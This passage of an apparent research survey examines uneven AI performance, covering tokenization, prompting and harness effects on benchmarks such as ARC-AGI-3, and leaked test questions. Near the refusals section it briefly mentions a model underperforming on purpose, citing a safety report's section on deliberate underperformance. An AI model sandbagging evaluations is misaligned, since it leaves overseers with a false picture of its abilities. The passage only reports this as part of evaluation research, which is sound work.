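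Tokens also seem to affect how well models find letter positions. For GPT-4o, errors correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter (about −0.25 on both position tasks), but token length wasn't the strongest correlate on average across the seven models. Apart from any effect of tokens, the position tasks required counting from 0. A model that started from 1 would overshoot every time, and the models did tend to overshoot when looking for a letter's last position.

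### Changing how the text is split

Experiments that change the tokens give more direct evidence than correlations do. The simplest method is to put spaces or other separators between the letters, but Uzan and Pinter object that this makes the input longer and unlike the text that models learn from. Studies that used this method reached conflicting conclusions.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) avoided the problem by leaving the text unchanged and feeding Llama-3.1-8B a separate token for each character. The model counted letters better this way than with its usual tokens, even though it had been trained on the usual ones. Models' tolerance of unusual splits also varies by language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

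The largest effects are in arithmetic. Some tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4". Someone adding 567 would want to line it up with "234", but this grouping splits those digits between two tokens. As *IGC* (2025) explains, a digit's place value then depends on how long the whole number is. Grouping from the right gives "1" and "234", so 567 lines up with "234".

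*Tokenization counts* (2024) forced right-to-left grouping by adding commas, as in 1,234. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, which removed about nine tenths of the errors. With one example, it rose from 68.5% to 95.6%. *Broken Tokens?* also found an improvement on ten-digit sums when it regrouped the digits without adding commas, which suggests that the commas themselves don't explain the whole gain. At least for these older models, much of the apparent weakness at arithmetic came from how the tokenizer grouped digits.

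Evidence from splitting the same word into different tokens is less convincing. In more than 11,000 trials, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (*Say Anything but This*, 2026) asked open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model returned the same word made from different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and argue that the model treats changing the tokens as a real replacement.

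Many of these phantom edits have a simpler explanation. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of them swapped one token for another, mostly versions of a word with and without a leading space. A word right after an opening bracket has no leading space, but it usually gains one when the bracket is removed. A model that copied the word and dropped the brackets would therefore produce a "phantom edit" without mistaking anything for a replacement. About 20% of cases used more tokens than the original, such as "un", "bel" and "ievable" for "unbelievable". Copying explains some of these less well.

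When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. This shows that the models could often find a replacement. It doesn't show that tokens caused the original failures, because blocking a word's tokens would push a model towards another word whatever the cause.

### Giving models the letters

A more demanding test is to build a model that reads and writes bytes, so that every letter is visible in its input. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bolmo* by converting Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The average score on two benchmarks of character-level tasks rose from 56.0 to 75.1.

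Most of that gain came from the additional training data, which included exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words. When Minixhofer and colleagues trained the original Olmo 3 on the same data without changing its tokenizer, it scored 71.0. So training accounts for about 15 of the 19 points, and switching to bytes for about 4. The exercises made up only 0.04% of the data and used none of the test words from the English benchmark. Three earlier byte models scored between 47 and 49, below the original Olmo 3, although they differed from it in other ways, probably including how much text they were trained on.

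Rabe and colleagues kept the tokens but added spelling information to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. In a model with roughly 0.9 billion parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Accuracy at spelling words backwards stayed at 0%, because both versions kept writing the words forwards. The models are tiny by current standards, but the result shows that a model with access to the letters can't automatically use them.

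Studies of models' internal states also suggest that models have at least some information about the letters in words. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes stored information about each word that doesn't depend on the prompt, and a later signal that depends on the question and grows with model size. To rule out lucky guesses, the paper measures how much better its readings of these states are than predictions from simpler facts, such as the word's length.

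### Counting with nothing hidden

Models also miscount long sequences when every item has its own token, which suggests that hidden letters are not the only obstacle. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) showed 205 models a repeated symbol, with another symbol between the copies, and asked how many copies there were. The median model usually gave the exact number up to 50 items, and the best did so up to 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, then failed within a narrow range of lengths.

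The choice of symbols still had an effect. One frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). But across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models explained 77% of the variation, while the format explained only 6%.

Reasoning didn't help overall. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change was zero, even though the typical model produced 224 times as much text with it on. But reasoning did help models track objects that swapped places, raising the limit in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan argue that a model can write down where each object is after each swap, but can't do the same when counting identical items, because nothing connects a note such as "40 so far" to a particular place in the sequence.

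This also suggests why letter counting in ordinary words is easier to fix. A model that reasons can write the letters of "strawberry" on separate numbered lines, which gives each letter its own token and a label.

### When developers train on the test

Conde and colleagues showed that training can easily remove a well-known failure, miscounting the r's in a word. They trained GPT-4o on a set of words labeled with the number of r's in each, then tested it on 7,790 other words. They did the same for "a" and "m".

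| Model | Errors counting "r" | Errors counting "a" | Errors counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained on "r" | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained on "a" | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Trained on "m" | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

The tokenizer stayed the same throughout, so tokens make letter counting harder to learn but not impossible. Training on "r" also nearly eliminated errors on "m" but barely changed those on "a", so success with one letter is weak evidence of success with another.

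Success with one word is even weaker evidence. Once developers have trained a model on the strawberry question, it can answer "3" without counting. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026 that they took as evidence of such training. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 had answered the original question correctly but failed on slight variations. Gemini failed when the word had an extra "r" and a parenthesis. The extra "r" changes the count, so a memorised answer would be wrong.

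These screenshots show that errors remained, but not how common they were, because Rabe and colleagues selected them from a few attempts to make the models fail. Gemini's failure also doesn't show whether the spelling or the parenthesis caused it. Once a letter-counting question becomes famous, evaluators need many new words, including invented ones, to measure the skill.

### Unfamiliar text, reasoning and code

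Larni and colleagues used random strings, which are a better test of unfamiliar text, but they tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Random strings made up half the items in four simple tasks, such as recognising palindromes and giving a string's length. The models with at least 27 billion parameters got 90% or more of the items right in 25 of 32 combinations of model, mode and task. Even mid-sized models therefore no longer typically fail at basic operations on unfamiliar strings.

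Reasoning has mixed effects on these tasks. It raised accuracy at giving the length of English words of six or more tokens from 46% to 75%. But with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes better without reasoning (95.2%) than with it (88.6%).

Tests that forbid a model from writing out its working can make it look much worse. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tells GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer. The paper measures a "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. One wrong answer sets the limit, so a model with a short horizon can still have a low error rate.

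One line of code can count letters exactly, but only if it receives the right text. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy their repeated sequences into a tool, and both models made mistakes beyond a few hundred items. A program that reads the text directly from a file avoids this problem.

How much these failures should count depends on the claim being made about the model. Adding commas to the numbers in a sum doesn't change the mathematics, so it is a fair correction in a test of arithmetic. A wrong letter count in a short word, given without any working, is weak evidence about reasoning. It still counts against a model that has to proofread text or check a DNA sequence without tools, because the tokenizer is part of the system performing the task.

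The difficulty of keeping an exact place in a long text looks more lasting. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions, such as the 900th and 920th. The best model got 6.75% right. Tokens make this harder, but Dai and Fan's results suggest that models would still lose count even if every character had its own token.

It is less clear that this limit makes models jagged by human standards. Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil could count without limit, but their models had no tools. Few people could find the 900th character of a page by eye, and neither study tested people under the same conditions.

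## Which apparent weaknesses disappeared with better prompts, tools or harnesses?

Putting commas into long numbers made models much better at addition without changing the models. This is a small example of elicitation, which is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's capabilities. They choose the instructions, worked examples, tools, number of attempts, how much the model may reason and what it remembers of earlier steps, and they sometimes train it further. Doing too little of this is called under-elicitation. It produces a score below what the model could achieve, which exaggerates jaggedness on weak tasks and hides it on strong ones.

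An early example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the arithmetic word problems in a benchmark called MultiArith, and an OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Someone who had tested the model only without that sentence would have thought it was very bad at multi-step arithmetic. Developers now train models to reason this way, so the phrase matters much less, but evaluators still have to decide how much reasoning to allow.

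Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques of this kind in 2023, including prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Different techniques helped with different tasks, so elicitation can change a model's relative strengths and weaknesses as well as its overall performance.

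### The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning doesn't rescue every task. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
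- In Checker Jumping, two groups of n checkers swap places along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for all of them on large ones. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left.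 Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the tests for the models' failures. He was clearly right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs, a boat that holds three can't get everyone across, so the models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. Those zeros don't measure the models' ability, but the results for smaller groups are still valid.

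Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, while the marking program accepted any valid solution. Finding the fewest moves is very hard in general, so a model that followed its instructions could have wasted effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

His argument about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which doesn't. But most models collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000. An earlier draft of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models had to list every earlier move at each step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop early, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

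Stopping early explains unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the original failures beyond about eight disks included illegal moves and repeated positions. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that wasn't using its reasoning mode. Asked to move seven disks, it illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23. It then generated another 40 moves, followed by a statement at move 63 that it had finished. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

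Occasional errors alone could produce much of the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is p^T. With p = 0.9999, it would complete 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. The score falls even though accuracy per token stays the same. A person writing out a thousand moves would probably make a mistake too, so failing at this isn't good evidence of jaggedness by human standards. But this calculation doesn't explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles grew.

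Lawsen changed the prompt, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is also a standard exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

The two sides' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. The models knew the method, since they could write it down and being given it didn't help. They failed when they had to carry it out by writing out hundreds of moves, which a model that can run its own program doesn't have to do.

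All this concerns models from early 2025, and output limits have grown since then. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google raised its output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million for Gemini 4 Argon. At ten tokens per move, a million tokens is enough for 16 disks.

### How a harness changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and loop of actions during a test. It matters most on tasks with many steps, such as the games in *ARC-AGI-3*. Frontier models scored under 1% on these games in March 2026. The score depends on both how much of each game the model completes and how few actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

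*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. Staff at ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, went through 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. But a replay in which a model loses track of a game doesn't show whether the model or the harness was at fault.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's weak performance to the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

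OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises old messages. These changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so the changes narrowed the gap between Sol and the average tester from about 35 points to 10. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible because its models train with their earlier reasoning available.

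In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results on unpublished games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
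|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results with the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, respectively, and were obtained at different effort settings. The setting hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. At maximum effort, the adapter run also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

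Strangely, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in visible text, which it can then keep in its notes.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to use for comparing models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to remember. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores, labelled.

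The same interface can still handicap some models more than others. When a harness discards private reasoning, a model that has learned to rely on it loses more than one that habitually writes everything down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some useful features.

The Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison between Astra and people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is demanding because it is the median number of actions among only the players who finished the level. The adapter score is also more relevant to people who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because both products retain reasoning and use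 compaction.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score with the adapter, 99.9%, and many reports compare it with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The adapter would presumably have raised Sol's score too, which this split doesn't show.

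### When the harness contains the answer

Other developers have built more elaborate harnesses, and some of their scores are weak evidence of the model's ability. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which ARC Prize hosts, includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into the software. Frontier models were scoring around 1% or less at the time, so nearly all of the credit for the harness's score should go to the people who wrote it.

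Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude's score from 0.25% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. A result on a single game can't show whether the harness provides a useful general memory or a solution to that game.

Notes can also carry answers from one model to another. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, by the software company Agno, reports ten of the company's own runs on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% in a "cold" run, compared with the 38.3% OpenAI had obtained from it on the public set. When Agno gave Sol's notes to other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78% and 96.42%, and Grok 4.6 scored 89.31%. None of the ten runs shows how Gemini or Grok would have done without the notes, so we can't tell whether they worked out the games or just followed Sol's instructions.

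Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The 99.95% is the vendor's own result. The best check on any of these harnesses would be for someone else to run it, unchanged, on games its developers had never seen. ARC Prize's Astra result is more convincing because the adapter supplies only general features and the games were unpublished.

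Memory and code don't guarantee success either. A harness called OpenClaw provided both and scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

### Unequal effort and refusals

Even legitimate elicitation creates false peaks when some tasks or models get more of it than others. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Astra's published score of 62.7% is its best from six settings. Astra leads by about 25 points instead of 33 when both models run at high effort on the Standard harness.

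The same thing can happen between domains. Suppose a model is one human standard deviation above average at both programming and planning with good elicitation, but only average at both with a basic setup. Its jaggedness index is 0 either way. If its developer builds an excellent harness for programming but evaluators test planning with the basic setup, the index rises to 0.5. This scenario is realistic because companies have built dedicated coding products, such as Codex and Claude Code, while a model's scores in other fields may come from a generic setup.

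The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have improved Opus 5's score with targeted data and reinforcement learning, although Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Such training could give a model real skill at these games without improving its planning elsewhere.

Some low scores come from how evaluators count missing answers. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, any task a model didn't get to counts as wrong. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong makes a model that refuses a task look unable to do it. Google is giving trusted cyber defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails, so they can use its full abilities. Testing the guarded version could make Argon look weaker at cybersecurity than it is, which would create a false weakness or hide a real strength.

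Whether to correct a score for refusals depends on what the score is meant to measure. Refusals limit what the public can do with a model, but they don't affect what someone could do with a copy without safeguards. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would let readers assess both. A model might also do badly on purpose, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and deliberate underperformance.

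### Failing with the remedy at hand

The right tool doesn't help a model that fails to detect the need for it. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked the leading models GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to make a web application for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. None could do it reliably from a single prompt. They could write the hundreds of lines of code for a board with movable pieces, but the most common failure was invalid chess positions.

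Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made an application containing a chess position in which Black was in check on White's turn. This is impossible in a legal game, because Black would have had to get out of check before White moved again. Claude Code had already imported chess libraries that could have detected the problem, but it didn't use them to check its positions, and it kept the same approach after several failures.

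Mineault and colleagues see this as a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course. Their evidence is informal, with no count of successes and failures, and they acknowledge that newer models may no longer have this particular problem.

A more careful prompt might also have prevented the failure. If the user had asked Claude Code to check every position with the library, it would probably have done so, but the user would then have supplied the missing step. That correction is fair if the claim is that a model can produce valid chess positions. But if the claim is that it can do a programmer's job without supervision, the failure should count, because noticing the need for a check is part of the task.

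The table lists the clearest cases, including some from earlier experiments on arithmetic, pictures and counting. "Vanished" and "persisted" describe what happened to each weakness in the models tested, and newer models may do better.

| Apparent weakness | Attempted remedy | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, 2022 model | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 17.7% → 78.7% | Shrank |
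| Adding long numbers, older model | Commas between groups of digits | 75.6% → 97.8% | Almost vanished |
| River Crossing with six or more pairs | Discarding puzzles with no solution | No valid failures left | Vanished |
| Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks | Asking for a program | Very high accuracy in a small test | Vanished |
| Tower of Hanoi, every move written out, early 2025 models | Supplying the algorithm | No benefit | Persisted |
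| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | 13.3% → 38.3% | Shrank |
| ARC-AGI-3 unpublished games, GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 62.7% → 99.9% | Vanished |
| ConceptARC puzzles shown as images, o3 | Access to Python | 5.6% → 29.2% | Shrank |
| Counting long runs of identical symbols | More reasoning | Median change of zero across 77 models | Persisted |
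| Invalid chess positions, Claude Code | Chess libraries already imported | Not used to check the positions | Persisted |

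## How much do leaked test questions raise the peaks?

Leaked test questions can make a model's score too high, unlike a poor harness, which makes it too low. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways it happens. Developers collect huge amounts of web text, including benchmark files and blog posts that explain the answers. They also train models on question-and-answer sets that may resemble test items, and some deliberately include test items to raise their scores.

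### What a model can learn from a leak

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths with 1,319 test questions. In one of them, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the task is to find how many bolts it takes in total. A model trained on this question and its answer could answer "3" without calculating anything. Training on a paraphrase about a coat and rolls of cloth would help in much the same way if the numbers stayed the same. In both cases, a right answer can create a false peak, because the model might fail when the numbers change.

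A leaked solution is harder to interpret because the model could memorise the steps or learn a method from them, and only its answers to other questions can show which. If the training data contains thousands of similar problems but not this one, a right answer reflects a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. For example, training GPT-4o to count the r's in words barely helped it count a's.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves and "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without training on its items. A benchmaxxed score on word problems may be accurate for word problems, but it becomes a false peak when someone treats it as evidence of general mathematical ability.

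### How much a leak adds

Suppose a share c of a test's items has leaked. If a model gets a fraction a of fresh items right and a fraction m of leaked ones, then:

observed score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

If 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of the leaked questions and 60% of the fresh ones right, it scores 67%, which is seven points too high. The excess is the leaked share multiplied by the gap between those two accuracies, so the same leak adds less to a stronger model's score. If the model got 90% of the fresh questions right, the leak would add only one point.

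The formula assumes that leaked items are as hard as the others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to leak, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. If the model would have got 80% of the leaked items right anyway, the leak adds three points instead of seven.

Leaks can also make a model look less jagged. If two tests have the same c and m, leaks multiply the gap between the model's scores by 1 − c. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1 after removing the effect of a hypothetical leak, in which 20% of the items on one or both tests leaked and the model got all of those right.

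| Test with the invented leak | Corrected z, mathematics | Corrected z, puzzles | Corrected J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| AIME only | 1.86 | −1.02 | 1.44 |
| ARC-AGI-1 only | 1.99 | −1.66 | 1.83 |
| Both | 1.86 | −1.66 | 1.76 |

A leak in the mathematics test raises the jaggedness index by only 0.06, because Gemini would have scored well without it. The same leak in the puzzles lowers the index by more than five times that amount, which hides jaggedness. Contamination therefore exaggerates jaggedness only when it is much heavier on a model's strong tests than on its weak ones.

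### Tests for contamination

Developers usually check for leaked questions by looking for strings of text that appear in both the training data and the test. GPT-4's developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters, and Llama 3's for runs of eight tokens, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can't run this check without the training data, and it misses paraphrased questions.

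Liu and colleagues showed that it can also miss text a model has effectively memorised. They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 and found 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. The remaining data contained near-duplicates and shorter fragments, and some passages were predictable, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, cut the figure to about 1%.

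A clean overlap check therefore doesn't rule out contamination, and completing a passage doesn't prove the exact passage was in the training data. Completion is stronger evidence when the text is long and odd. Qin and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with their reference solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

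Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the answer. The method still wrongly flagged items in WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, because a model that sees one sentence can guess the other. It can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorised an item without reciting it.

Another method compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. But Xiao and Cheng (2026) report in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, base models that had not been trained on the questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method also fails if the paraphrases leaked. When researchers deliberately trained models on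 the paraphrases, the method did not detect it, but a comparison with newly written questions revealed an advantage of 33 points.

Evaluators can also use questions published after a model's training. Rolling tests such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new ones, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent date doesn't guarantee a clean test. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests, found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems already online. The eight were mostly easier problems and didn't affect the overall results.

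New questions also don't stay new for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that websites and other datasets copy benchmarks quickly. Even restricted benchmarks can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on the output of another.

### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

Two studies from 2024 tested whether GSM8K scores would hold up on new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems or 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

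The table shows some of the results. The last column shows the same comparison with a different prompt. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
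| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think strong models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral probably hadn't cleaned the training data for that model alone. The formula predicts the same pattern, because a leak can add little to a score that is already high.

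The drops are imprecise, as the last column shows. With a different prompt, DeepSeek-Math 7B went from scoring 3.1 points higher on the new problems to 6.4 points lower, because its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%. Even GPT-4o's near-zero drop has a margin of error of about two points.

Zhang and colleagues also doubted that leaks explained all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, for instance by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

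The other study, *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 53% on the originals to 41.4%, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed. This would happen if models had memorised answers, but also if they were sensitive to numbers for some other reason.

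Ivanova and colleagues criticised Mirzadeh and colleagues for treating each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, and when the critics allowed for this, the drops were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their approach but agreed that the drops aren't significant under the critics' assumptions.

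The two studies' results also differ for Llama 3 8B, which lost five or six points on GSM1k with the standard prompt but almost nothing on GSM-Symbolic. Both studies are good evidence that some smaller models' scores didn't fully carry over to new questions, but neither gives a reliable way to correct a particular model's score.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant detail to each question, such as a few kiwis being smaller than average. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96% on the originals to 77.4%. With the added detail, each question tests both arithmetic and the ability to ignore distractions, so the drop doesn't measure contamination.

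### Leaks in newer models

*MathArena* compared more than 50 models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Many scored 10% to 20% higher on the older contest than their 2025 results would predict. This gap supports using new contests, although some of it could come from differences between the two years' problems.

In a test of four base models from 2026, Qin and colleagues found very different amounts of leakage. For eight of the 20 benchmarks, the table gives the share of the test that a model recited in full.

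| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
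| MMLU (academic subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek and Hy3 each lost less than two points.

These corrected scores are lower bounds, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. That 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions not flagged as leaked, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right. If it would do equally well on fresh questions, the leak raised its score by about five points rather than 74. The true increase is probably more than five points, since ERNIE may also have memorised questions that it didn't recite.

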